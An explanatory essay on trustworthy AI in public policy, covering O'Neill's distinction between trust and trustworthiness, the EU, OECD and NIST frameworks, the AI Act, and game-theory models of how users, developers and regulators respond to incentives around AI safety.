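# Trustworthy AI as a Governance Concern, and the Case for Oversight That Keeps Pace with Capability

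## What trustworthy AI means and why governments took it up

In public policy, trustworthy AI means artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. The term came into wide use in 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets shared policy standards, and an expert group working for the European Union both issued principles for it. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers both software that ranks job applicants and a chatbot that answers medical questions.

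Trustworthy AI is a concern of AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. Governance includes oversight, in which someone with the access and authority to demand changes checks AI systems and their developers (the companies and laboratories that build AI models). Governments, researchers and many developers hold that people cannot judge for themselves whether an AI system deserves their trust, and that institutions therefore have to do the checking and keep up with systems that improve quickly.

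### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or institution despite the risk of being let down. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make the system or institution deserve that reliance, whether or not anyone relies on it. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has spent much of her career stressing this difference. In *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill (2013) calls the popular goal of building more trust a "stupid aim". In the talk behind that text, which VoiceTube transcribed, she says the aim should be "more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy". Trust is called well-placed, or calibrated, when it matches how trustworthy its object is.

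Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to check a photograph of a patient's mole, and the system classes the mole as harmless. The patient trusts the system if she goes home without asking for a biopsy. But whether the system is trustworthy depends on how often it misses melanomas on skin like hers, whether the clinic runs the same version that somebody tested, and whether the manufacturer tells clinics about failures it learns of. She could die if she trusts a system that often misses melanomas, and she could also be harmed if she ignores a warning from a system that is more accurate than the clinic's doctors.

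O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives real cases of both errors. Professionals handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than the disease. She also explains why opinion polls are little help here. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in the UK, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. People can hold such attitudes towards a whole profession without any evidence about a particular doctor or journalist. Similarly, a poll showing that nine in ten patients trusted the mole system would give the tenth no reason to trust it. Evidence of trustworthiness is harder to find than evidence of trust, partly because anyone who is untrustworthy has to hide the fact.

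For O'Neill, trust is well placed when the other party is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. The mole system might be excellent on adults' moles and useless on children's rashes, so it can only be judged trustworthy for a particular task. Competence and reliability apply to software fairly easily, since a tester can count errors. Honesty does not, because it is a quality of the manufacturer and the clinic. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be trustworthy at all or only dependable.

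People can judge the newsagent or the neighbour from repeated dealings, but this method fails with strangers, opaque institutions and specialised knowledge. In *The quest for trustworthiness*, O'Neill (2009) asks how inexpert patients and citizens can judge experts at all. She answers in the audit lecture that they need indirect evidence, such as a guarantee, a professional qualification or an auditor's report. Systems of accountability, including audit, therefore give institutions a reason to behave well, by finding and punishing bad conduct, and give less expert people evidence for deciding whom to trust.

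A system can do one job and fail at the other. O'Neill's example is the medical consent form, which doctors must use and which is often so complex that patients sign it without understanding it. The doctors may be entirely trustworthy, but the form gives the patient no usable evidence of that. Simplifying the information can make it misleading. School league tables are easy to read because they count an exam pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other, which O'Neill notes is widely doubted. The mole system could have either problem. A long technical file might keep its manufacturer careful but leave the patient uninformed, while a green sticker on the machine might be easy for her to understand but wrong.

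### How the phrase entered policy

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for ethics guidelines. In its December 2018 draft, the group already made the commercial argument that an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI" and that Europe could build its own brand on it. An open consultation drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019.

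According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with applicable laws and regulations, and ethical AI respects ethical principles and values. Robust AI works reliably, both technically and in the social setting where people use it. The guidelines set seven requirements under these headings. The right-hand column below adds where someone would have to look to verify each one.

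| Requirement | What the expert group asks for | Where a checker would look |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and keep control of the system | Mainly the organisation that uses the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reliability, reproducible results, a fallback plan | Mainly the system |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, sound data, rules on who may see the data | The data and the organisation that holds it |
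| Transparency | Traceable data and decisions, explanations that suit the listener, notice that one is dealing with an AI | The system and the company's disclosures |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, a say for those affected | Error rates across groups, and whom the developer consulted |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all people, including future generations, and care for the environment | Effects on the world outside the system |
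| Accountability | Clear responsibility for outcomes, auditability, redress for those harmed | Institutions |

Of the EU's requirements, only technical robustness and safety mainly concerns how the software performs, and even that includes a fallback plan, which an organisation has to write and rehearse. Accountability lies almost entirely outside the software. Testing the mole system on ten thousand photographs can show how often it errs, but not whether a patient has anywhere to complain about an error or whether anyone at the clinic has the power to switch the system off. So a developer cannot meet the EU's standard by engineering alone, and an outsider verifying a claim of trustworthiness has to inspect organisations as well as models.

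The experts used "oversight" in the requirement on human agency to mean arrangements such as a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, a human "on the loop", who watches the system run and can step in, and a human "in command", who decides whether and when to use the system. Checking an individual AI output or decision is human review, which is different from oversight of the developer, because a company can do plenty of human review while nobody outside it checks anything.

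The guidelines had no legal force. In July 2020, after a pilot phase in the second half of 2019, the group released the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which turned its requirements into a practical checklist for developers and organisations that deploy AI. The list is a self-assessment, filled in by the people who built the system or want to use it.

The OECD adopted its own recommendation on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU guidelines, and describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the signatories were the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The following month, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from the recommendation. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, on the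 2024 update, reports that 47 jurisdictions support the recommendation, including the EU.

There are five OECD principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The OECD principles overlap heavily with the EU's seven requirements and are not legally binding. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet. The organisation has revised the text twice, in November 2023 to update the definition of an AI system and in May 2024 to take account of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Under one of the 2024 changes, people should be able to safely override, repair or retire systems that risk causing undue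 harm or behave in undesired ways.

In the United States, the work fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary risk management framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, meaning that it consistently does what it is meant to do. It is safe, and it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps. People can get information about it and know who answers for it, and they can understand how it reached a result and what the result means. It protects privacy and treats people fairly, with harmful bias kept under control. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and describes trustworthiness as "a social concept" that is "only as strong as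 its weakest characteristics". It is more open than the EU group about conflicts among the goals. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which in turn affects judgements about fairness. According to NIST, measurement can expose these trade-offs, but how to settle them depends on the values at stake.

NIST is revising that framework, and not only for technical reasons. According to a notice on the page for the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Official definitions of trustworthy AI can therefore change when the government changes.

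The EU's AI Act brought the phrase "trustworthy AI" into binding law. The European Commission's *Article 1* page lists among the regulation's purposes promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page describes the goal as AI that is "safe, ethical and trustworthy". The Act bans certain practices, imposes requirements on high-risk systems and includes rules for general-purpose models. It also provides for market surveillance and enforcement, on a staggered timetable. Unlike the 2020 checklist, it allows someone other than the developer to demand changes.

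Governments took up the idea because they wanted to protect people from harm and because they wanted people to use AI. Nearly all of these texts give both reasons. The OECD's recommendation calls trustworthiness a key factor in the technology's "diffusion and adoption" and discusses making it a "competitive parameter" in world markets. The two aims are compatible only when trust is well placed. A government that cared only about uptake could get some of it from a reassuring label on a bad product, which is the outcome O'Neill warns against.

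### The argument for oversight that keeps pace

A regulator can test an AI system with a single job, like the one that reads moles, against that job. Much of the present debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which people use in thousands of ways that the developer never listed. These models have worsened what scholars of regulation call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. The OECD's recommendation cites AI's "rapid development" as a reason for a "stable policy environment", though elsewhere the current text calls on governments for an "agile" one.

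Some developers are trying to build human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how to define it, whether it will arrive and, if so, when.

The case for stronger and faster oversight runs in five steps:

1. Users cannot check AI systems for themselves.
2. Developers' incentives do not ensure that the systems are safe.
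3. Outside oversight can make systems safer and trust in them better placed.
4. The capability of AI is rising faster than oversight of it.
5. So governments and other institutions must strengthen oversight and speed it up.

The claims about users and developers (steps 1 and 2) support regulation only if both are true. If patients could tell a good mole system from a bad one, they would avoid the bad one, and its manufacturer would lose money without a regulator's involvement. If manufacturers had enough reason to sell only safe systems, patients would not need to tell them apart. Researchers can test what users detect by giving people AI advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. Reliability tests are also relevant, because a system that fails in unexpected cases is hard to judge from ordinary experience. Theory can predict how competition affects safety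 spending, but companies' conduct is better evidence of their incentives. That evidence includes the incidents their systems have been involved in and whether they kept to self-regulation, the safety rules they set and enforce for themselves, when doing so was expensive.

Step 3 contains two claims, that oversight makes products safer and that it makes trust better placed. They correspond to O'Neill's two jobs of accountability and need different evidence. The first is partly a historical question. Aircraft, medicines and nuclear power have had regulators for decades and have long records of accidents, though the lessons apply to AI only as far as AI resembles them. Experiments on labels and certificates can examine the second claim, provided they check that people come to trust good systems more and bad ones less, since a label that raises trust in everything would fail. Theory is relevant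 to both claims because much depends on who pays the checkers and what they get to see, whether they are government inspectors or independent evaluators, the outside bodies that test models or inspect developers' safety work.

The claim that capability is outrunning oversight (step 4) compares two speeds, so it needs evidence about both. Capability tests provide evidence of how fast AI is progressing. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The evidence on oversight comes from the record of governments and evaluators, which shows how long a rule takes to go from proposal to enforcement and how far testing methods keep up with the models. Forecasts of human-level AI are also relevant, because an early arrival would leave less time to close any gap between capability and oversight. But that gap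 could open long before AI reached human level, and it could exist even if AI never did.

Besides the other four steps, the conclusion (step 5) needs a judgement that the harm oversight prevents outweighs the delay to useful products, the expense, and the power it gives to overseers. Someone could accept all four steps and still think that the available regulators would oversee AI badly. Opinion surveys are relevant because they show what the public wants from its institutions and how large a trade-off it says it would accept. As with the mole system, though, they cannot show which institutions or systems deserve the public's trust.

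## Theory: whether rules and regulators can make AI worth trusting

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that nobody can trust a machine. If they are right, "trustworthy AI" is an odd thing for lawmakers to promise. In *No One Should Trust AI*, a short essay for the United Nations University, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She argues that software is not a peer, so it cannot be trusted in this sense. She also thinks people should not need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that outsiders can find out how likely it is to do its task and which humans to blame when it fails. For example, she writes that after every fatal driverless-car crash up to then, the world learned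 within a week what the car had perceived, how it had interpreted its sensor readings and why it had acted as it did.

Bryson rejects the common claim that AI is too complex for this kind of accountability. Banks and governments are run by people whose brains, she writes, are "far more inscrutable" than any machine, yet societies have held them to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what. She wants developers to log what code they wrote and which software and data they used, test before release and monitor afterwards, and pay for damage unless they can prove they took this care. She opposes legal personhood for AI systems, which she calls "the ultimate shell company", because losing money or liberty does not deter a program.

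The car is a favourable example, though, because a crash is hard to miss and investigators can go through the sensor logs. If a chatbot talks a patient out of seeing a doctor, the patient may never connect the chatbot with any harm that follows, and even a complete log of the conversation would not show why the model gave that advice.

The philosopher Mark Ryan reaches a similar conclusion in *In AI We Trust* (2020), which sorts definitions of trust into three accounts. On the rational account, trust is a calculation about whether the other party will perform. The affective account adds a belief in the other party's goodwill, and the normative account adds a belief that the other party will act because it ought to. All three involve confidence, vulnerability and a belief in the other party's competence, and a patient who uses an AI system to check a mole can have all of these. But she would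 have reason to feel betrayed by a doctor who lied to her, and not by the software, which has neither goodwill nor obligations. AI therefore satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan regards as mere reliance. He worries that talk of trusting AI draws attention away from the companies behind it. The guidelines from the EU's expert group gave him some cause for this, since they listed the technology itself among the things people should be able to trust, along with its designers and the wider system around it.

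This dispute is partly about what "trust" means. If it just means willingness to rely on something, a patient can trust a machine, and Ryan would only object that this should be called reliance. But the objection also matters in practice. O'Neill makes honesty a condition of well-placed trust, and software cannot be honest. If a government certifies an AI system as trustworthy based on its error rate, the certification does not cover whether the manufacturer reports failures.

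Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the expert group, raised the objection in an op-ed the week the guidelines came out, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and argued that robust AI would just make an unethical company or government better at behaving unethically. He also said that the phrase was really about developing future markets, and that the ethics debates were "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. Times Higher Education reported a speech in Paris in which he accused corporations of "ethics washing", meaning that they cultivate ethical debate to delay or avoid regulation.

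There is evidence for part of this charge. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* counts 23 company employees among the 52 experts, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. It reports that industry representatives pushed the group to drop the term "red lines", and the final text uses "concerns" and "tensions" instead. So companies probably weakened the guidelines. Whether the guidelines delayed regulation is much less clear, since two years later the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which bans some practices outright. Metzinger himself called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, a commentary on the Commission's 2020 White Paper, repeats the conceptual objection but still calls the emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

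### Acceptable risk and who judges it

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2023), by Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, examines how the Commission's 2021 proposal treats trustworthiness, leaving aside whether machines can be objects of trust. It concludes that the proposal confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal prohibits systems whose risks are unacceptable and requires the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable. High-risk systems must also undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before they go on sale, and those that pass in effect count as trustworthy.

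Deciding what is acceptable takes a value judgement, and the proposal mostly left that judgement to the developer. For many high-risk systems, developers could choose between checking their own work and hiring an outside auditor. The people an AI system makes decisions about had no defined role. Laux and colleagues also object to the timing, because they think developers and users of AI have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and can't establish it once and for all before a sale. Passing an assessment in January is little evidence that the mole system will still be trustworthy when the manufacturer ships a new version in June or a clinic starts using it on children.

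Using risk rules to produce trust is also difficult because researchers do not know whether trust in institutions makes people accept the risks those institutions manage. Surveys find only that the two tend to go together. If trust in regulators makes people accept a technology, people will have to trust the AI Act before it can increase their trust in AI. If a person's general attitude to the technology comes first, experience with AI will matter more than any certificate. Laux and colleagues concentrate on public services, where the problem is worse because citizens often cannot go elsewhere. They cite the Dutch authorities' prediction of welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods and a Danish scheme that profiled families to find vulnerable children, both of which were widely criticised and ended. They add that groups that have historically suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust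 signals that everyone else accepts.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* reads the same arrangement more favorably. High-risk systems must carry the CE marking, which shows that a product conforms to EU law. A buyer who cannot test a system can rely on the mark instead, and public authorities supervise the certification. This is the kind of indirect evidence O'Neill recommends. Market surveillance also continues after the sale, so the Act's line between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems is less final than Laux and colleagues suggest. Their objection to who judges trustworthiness is harder to answer. When a manufacturer assesses its own system, the mark is backed by the manufacturer's word and the threat of a later penalty, so its value depends on whether authorities impose that penalty.

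The argument continued after the Act became law. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) observes that the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust, in either people or institutions. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, finds that trustworthy AI still has no widely agreed definition and attributes this to differences of worldview that more technical work would not remove.

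### Institutions that assume people will fail

If honesty and responsibility belong to people, then it is natural to place trust in the whole arrangement around an AI system. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024) take this position on AI in public administration in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*. They argue that people have to judge the software together with the habits of the office that uses it and the rules that bind that office, and they call the appropriate attitude "watchful trust".

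Democratic theory helps explain how an institution might earn such trust. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka noticed that democracies guard against their own officials by limiting terms of office, dividing powers and letting citizens sue the state. People can trust a government because its design assumes that officials may abuse their power, which Sztompka called the paradox of democracy. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) applies this idea to the people who oversee AI. Some review the AI's output before a decision is made, like the doctor who reads the mole system's result before deciding on a biopsy. Others, such as auditors, come in afterwards and can only correct what has gone wrong. Both groups may lack competence or have reasons to overlook problems.

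Laux condenses Sztompka's list of twelve democratic precautions into six principles for AI. An organisation that uses AI should justify its arrangements, ideally with test results showing that its human reviewers catch errors. Developers should have to change auditors from time to time, since an auditor who hopes for the next contract has a reason to please the client. More than one person should make each important decision, for the same reason that courts use a jury of twelve. No overseer should hold unlimited power, and rival overseers of similar skill should be able to check each other. People harmed by a decision should be able to appeal or sue. The public should be told plainly whether a human is really involved. Research suggests that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, which gives companies a reason to pretend that one is.

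The principles conflict with each other. A new auditor is more independent than the old one but knows less about the system. Groups can correct individual mistakes, but they can also amplify them or become polarised. The AI Act proposal required two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems. Laux remarks that if the aim was better judgement, there should have been a third, because two people are too few to average out errors. He judges that all the applicable principles help with bad incentives, but that their effect on competence is uncertain and, for rotation, possibly negative. This is a serious reservation for frontier models, because few people understand them well enough to audit them. As a design proposal, the paper gives reasons to expect that built-in distrust would lead to well-placed trust in AI, but it does not test this.

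Political scientists have since developed the point that distrust can be useful. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* treats distrust as a separate attitude rather than merely a lack of trust, so a patient can trust the mole system's accuracy and distrust its manufacturer's failure reports. Distrust that works through proper oversight prevents misconduct. Maggetti and Busuioc (2025), in *Worthy of Trust?*, describe trust as a "feel-good" concept that nobody can be against, and find the research full of advice on how to raise it. They add in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust* that such advice often ignores whether the AI deserves the trust. To keep trust calibrated, a government would sometimes have to lower the public's trust in a product, which is awkward if it also wants people to use AI.

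### Why safe products can lose out

There is an economic argument for why this should need an institution. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

The same reasoning applies to the mole system. Suppose a safe version costs €8,000 to make and is worth €10,000 to a clinic, while an unsafe version costs €2,000 and is worth €3,000. If clinics could tell them apart, both would sell, and each safe sale would leave the clinic and manufacturer a combined €2,000 better off. Now suppose clinics cannot tell them apart, and half the systems on offer are safe. A system is then worth €6,500 on average, and no clinic will pay more. The makers of safe systems cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market.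 Clinics work out that only unsafe systems remain and pay at most €3,000. Safe systems would survive only if they made up at least five in seven of those on offer, because the average value would otherwise be less than €8,000.

Akerlof's numerical example is more extreme. Car quality, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at q, and a buyer values it at 1.5q. At a price p (up to 2), owners offer only the cars they value at p or less, whose average quality is p/2. On average, these cars are worth 1.5 × p/2 to a buyer, or three-quarters of the price. So nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner.

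The problem is in one way worse for AI than for Akerlof's used cars, because his car owners were stuck with the car they had, while an AI developer chooses how much to spend on safety. Even in a market where most mole systems are safe and clinics pay €8,000, a manufacturer could switch to the unsafe version and save €6,000 on each sale. But the conclusion depends on buyers staying ignorant. Akerlof described several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences, none of which has to come from the state. Repeat customers who notice failures will also punish a bad seller. Economists can use laboratory markets to test how far safe products disappear. For AI, much depends on whether users would notice the failure. They would notice a clumsy translation, but they would not notice a missed melanoma until it was too late.

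A regulator could supply the missing information or fine the makers of unsafe products. But regulators are also people with their own interests, and the lemons argument gives no reason why they would do their job.

### A model with users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, built a mathematical model in which users, developers and regulators all respond to incentives. They had in mind cases where a government delegates enforcement to others, such as private audit firms, with their own profits to consider. The model uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever is doing better. Nobody in it needs to be fully rational or well informed. One user, one developer and one regulator meet at random. The user either trusts and adopts the AI system or refuses it, the developer complies with safety rules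 or violates them, and the regulator enforces the rules or shirks.

The symbols below are those of Alalawi and colleagues. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Share of users who trust | varies |
| y | Share of developers who comply | varies |
| z | Share of regulators who enforce | varies |
| b_U | User's benefit from adopting a safe system | 4 |
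| ε | Fraction of that benefit which an unsafe system gives; negative if it does harm | −0.25 |
| b_P | Developer's income from a sale | 4 |
| c_P | Developer's extra cost of complying | 1 |
| u | Penalty on a developer caught violating | 2 |
| b_R | Regulator's funding, which arrives only if the user adopts | 3 |
| c_R | Regulator's cost of enforcing | 1 |
| v | Regulator's further cost of punishing a violator | 1 |

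With three parties and two options each, there are eight possible encounters. In the basic model they pay as follows.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Complies | Enforces | b_U = 4 | b_P − c_P = 3 | b_R − c_R = 2 |
| Trusts | Complies | Shirks | b_U = 4 | b_P − c_P = 3 | b_R = 3 |
| Trusts | Violates | Enforces | εb_U = −1 | b_P − u = 2 | b_R − c_R − v = 1 |
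| Trusts | Violates | Shirks | εb_U = −1 | b_P = 4 | b_R = 3 |
| Refuses | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −c_P = −1 | −c_R = −1 |
| Refuses | Complies | Shirks | 0 | −c_P = −1 | 0 |
| Refuses | Violates | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −c_R = −1 |
| Refuses | Violates | Shirks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take the developer first. Complying always costs c_P. It saves the developer the penalty u, but only in encounters where the user adopts the system and the regulator enforces, and a share x·z of encounters are like that. So compliance pays only if

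u·x·z > c_P.

With the example's numbers, developers comply only if x·z exceeds one half. If 90% of users trust and 50% of regulators enforce, x·z is 0.45 and developers cut corners, but if the shares are 80% and 70%, it is 0.56 and they comply.

A user gains b_U from a safe system and εb_U from an unsafe one, so trusting yields b_U[y + ε(1 − y)] more than refusing on average. In the example this difference is 5y − 1, so users do better by trusting when more than a fifth of developers comply.

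For the regulator, enforcing costs c_R in every encounter, plus v whenever a violator has sold to a trusting user, which happens in a share x(1 − y) of encounters. The funding b_R arrives whether the regulator enforces or not. Enforcing therefore beats shirking by

−c_R − x(1 − y)v,

which is always negative. Regulators who shirk do better, others copy them, and z falls to zero. Then u·x·z is zero as well, and developers violate however large the penalty is. If u were 2,000 instead of 2, it would make no difference in the end.

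Alalawi and colleagues show that the basic model has only two stable outcomes. If an unsafe system is still somewhat useful to users (ε above zero), everyone ends up adopting unsafe AI. If it harms them (ε below zero), nobody adopts AI at all. This resembles the result in the lemons market, except that the cause is the regulator rather than the product.

The paper's first remedy is to give regulators a reward, b_fo, each time they catch a violator with a trusting user. Enforcing then beats shirking by −c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v), which can be positive. But when every developer complies (y = 1), there are no violators to catch, so the expression returns to −c_R and enforcement decays. Some simulations cycled endlessly as a result. In these, safe development cost 0.5, the penalty was 1.5, enforcement cost 0.5, and the reward exceeded the cost of punishing by 1.5. With all users trusting, those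 numbers make enforcement worthwhile only while more than a third of developers violate, and compliance worthwhile only while more than a third of regulators enforce. So when violations are common, regulators start enforcing, developers begin to comply, regulators stop enforcing, and violations return. In simulations with finite populations, trust never developed if unsafe AI was harmful.

The paper's list of stable states for harmful AI also includes one in which users trust and developers comply even though no regulator enforces the rules. Under the payoff table, this state isn't stable, because a developer gains c_P by breaking the rules and nobody punishes it.

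### Users who trust only regulators with a good record

The other remedy works through users. Suppose that each regulator's record is public, and that users adopt an AI system only if its regulator has a good one. A regulator who shirks then loses the user and the funding that comes with the user. The developer's condition stays as it was, but enforcing now beats shirking by

−c_R + b_R·x + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v),

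where x is the share of users who trust on this condition. The new term, b_R·x, is the funding that shirking puts at risk.

For simplicity, the example assumes that the reward for catching a violator equals the cost of punishing it (b_fo = v), so the last term drops out. The table shows what each party gets in two opposite situations, and what it would get if it alone changed its behaviour.

| | Everyone trusts on condition, complies, enforces | If this party alone switched | Everyone refuses, violates, shirks | If this party alone switched |
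|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Regulator | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When everyone behaves well, each party loses by switching. The user would give up a useful product, the developer would save 1 but pay a penalty of 2, and the regulator would save 1 but lose 3 in funding. Full compliance is therefore stable, and returns after small disturbances. In general, this stability requires u to exceed c_P and b_R to exceed c_R.

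But the state without trust or compliance also persists. Because no users adopt AI, a developer who complies pays for safety but sells nothing, and a regulator who enforces the rules pays to do so but receives no funding. Users are indifferent, since a user who would trust a good regulator finds none and gets a payoff of zero, the same as a user who always refuses.

That indifference leaves a way out, because no payoff stops the share of users willing to trust conditionally from drifting upwards. In the example, regulators gain 3x − 1 more from enforcing than from shirking, where x is that share, so they start to enforce once more than a third of users are willing. Developers comply only if more than half of users are willing, even when every regulator enforces. Between a third and a half, users adopt systems that have a diligent regulator but an unsafe developer, get hurt, and stop trusting,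 which reverses the progress. Above a half, the outcome depends on whether developers change before disappointed users leave. So regulation that would work well once established may never start without a push, for example from a government that pays for enforcement before there is a market to fund it. Alalawi and colleagues recommend something similar, namely public investment in the capacity to assess large AI systems and subsidies for organisations that show promise as evaluators.

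In simulations with 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, conditional trust led to safe development and wide adoption, with or without the reward for regulators, as long as enforcement was cheap (0.5, against funding of 4). When enforcement cost 5, conditional trust was not enough. This follows from the formula, because a regulator whose costs exceed its funding gains nothing by keeping its users. Where unsafe AI was still moderately useful, discerning users ended up worse off, because they turned down products that would have benefited them.

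That last result bears on the claim that oversight has to keep up with capability. Alalawi and colleagues point out that testing a frontier model takes expensive computing hardware and people whom developers also want to hire. If more capable models cost more to test and funding does not rise to match, c_R will eventually exceed b_R. The cooperative state then disappears from the model, even if nothing about developers and users has changed.

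### Repeated dealings and the cost of checking

In this model a user adopts an AI system once, while real users return to the same system day after day. A larger group that includes several of the same researchers has built a version with repeated dealings. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, also change what trust means. A user trusts a developer to the extent that she checks up on it less, which researchers can observe, for instance by recording whether people verify a chatbot's answers. Checking costs something each time. Developers either always supply a safe product or always an unsafe one, and those who supply an unsafe one pay a fine when users adopt it. Users have five strategies:

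- always adopt, and never check;
- never adopt;
- adopt at first, check every round, and continue only while the product is safe (game theorists call this tit for tat);
- start with tit for tat, but after several safe rounds in a row relax and check only now and then;
- start with tit for tat, but after several unsafe rounds in a row stay away and check only now and then.

In the simulations, a developer's earnings depend heavily on whether users check for safety. Each sale brings in 4, safety costs 0.5 per round, and there are ten rounds. If the fine is 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who always adopts, while a safe one earns 3.5, so cutting corners pays. When the user starts by checking, the unsafe developer sells once and then loses the customer, earning an average of 0.39 per round. The user doesn't have to check every round. Someone who checks the first three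 rounds, finds them safe, and then checks a quarter of the time makes an average of 4.75 checks in ten rounds.

The model has three main long-run outcomes. In the first, developers build unsafe AI and nobody adopts it, which is stable whenever unsafe AI harms its users. In the second, everybody adopts unsafe AI, which is stable if that AI is still of some use and the fine is lower than the cost of safety. In the third, everybody adopts safe AI, which is stable if the fine is higher than the cost of safety. When unsafe AI is harmful and the fine exceeds the cost of safety, the first and third outcomes are both stable, so this model has the same trap as the earlier one.

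In simulations where the fine was only a fifth of the cost of safety, the cost of checking had a large effect. When checking was cheap, all developers soon became safe. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of the benefit of a safe product, behaviour cycled. Once developers were safe, users gained nothing by checking, so more and more stopped, and cutting corners became profitable again. When a check cost 1, users stopped checking early, developers took advantage, and adoption collapsed. Bashir and colleagues conclude that policymakers should keep checking cheap, which is a precise version of the familiar demand for transparency. They also warn against users trusting completely. Each user who stops checking saves a little money but weakens the pressure on developers to be safe, from which all other users benefit.

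Users can easily check only some of what AI tells them. A lawyer can look up the cases that a chatbot cites, but a patient cannot verify a reading of her mole without the biopsy that the system was meant to spare her, so checking would cancel out most of the product's benefit. The model therefore supports leaving some uses of AI largely to their users, but it also shows why that would fail in medicine unless the fine were enough to deter untrustworthy AI.

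### The assumptions behind the results

Each of the two models leaves out a problem that the other includes. In Bashir and colleagues' model, users pay for information, but fines are automatic and no regulator has interests of its own. The earlier model, by Alalawi and colleagues, shows why automatic fines are doubtful, since its regulators gain from shirking unless something stops them. But it lets users see every regulator's record accurately and for free. A patient who cannot judge the mole system would have to judge whoever certified it, so O'Neill's problem recurs with the certifier. That may still be progress, because there are fewer regulators than products and they have longer histories. But a regulator whose job is to prevent rare disasters can have a spotless record for years without having done anything.

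How regulators are funded matters just as much. In the model, funding depends on adoption, so users can reduce a bad regulator's income by staying away. This could describe private audit firms or certifiers funded by fees. A ministry funded by general taxation would lose no money when users stayed away, so ministers, courts or voters would have to discipline it. The model also contains many regulators, which users can compare and which copy one another. In a country with a single AI regulator, citizens can only accept that regulator or refuse the product.

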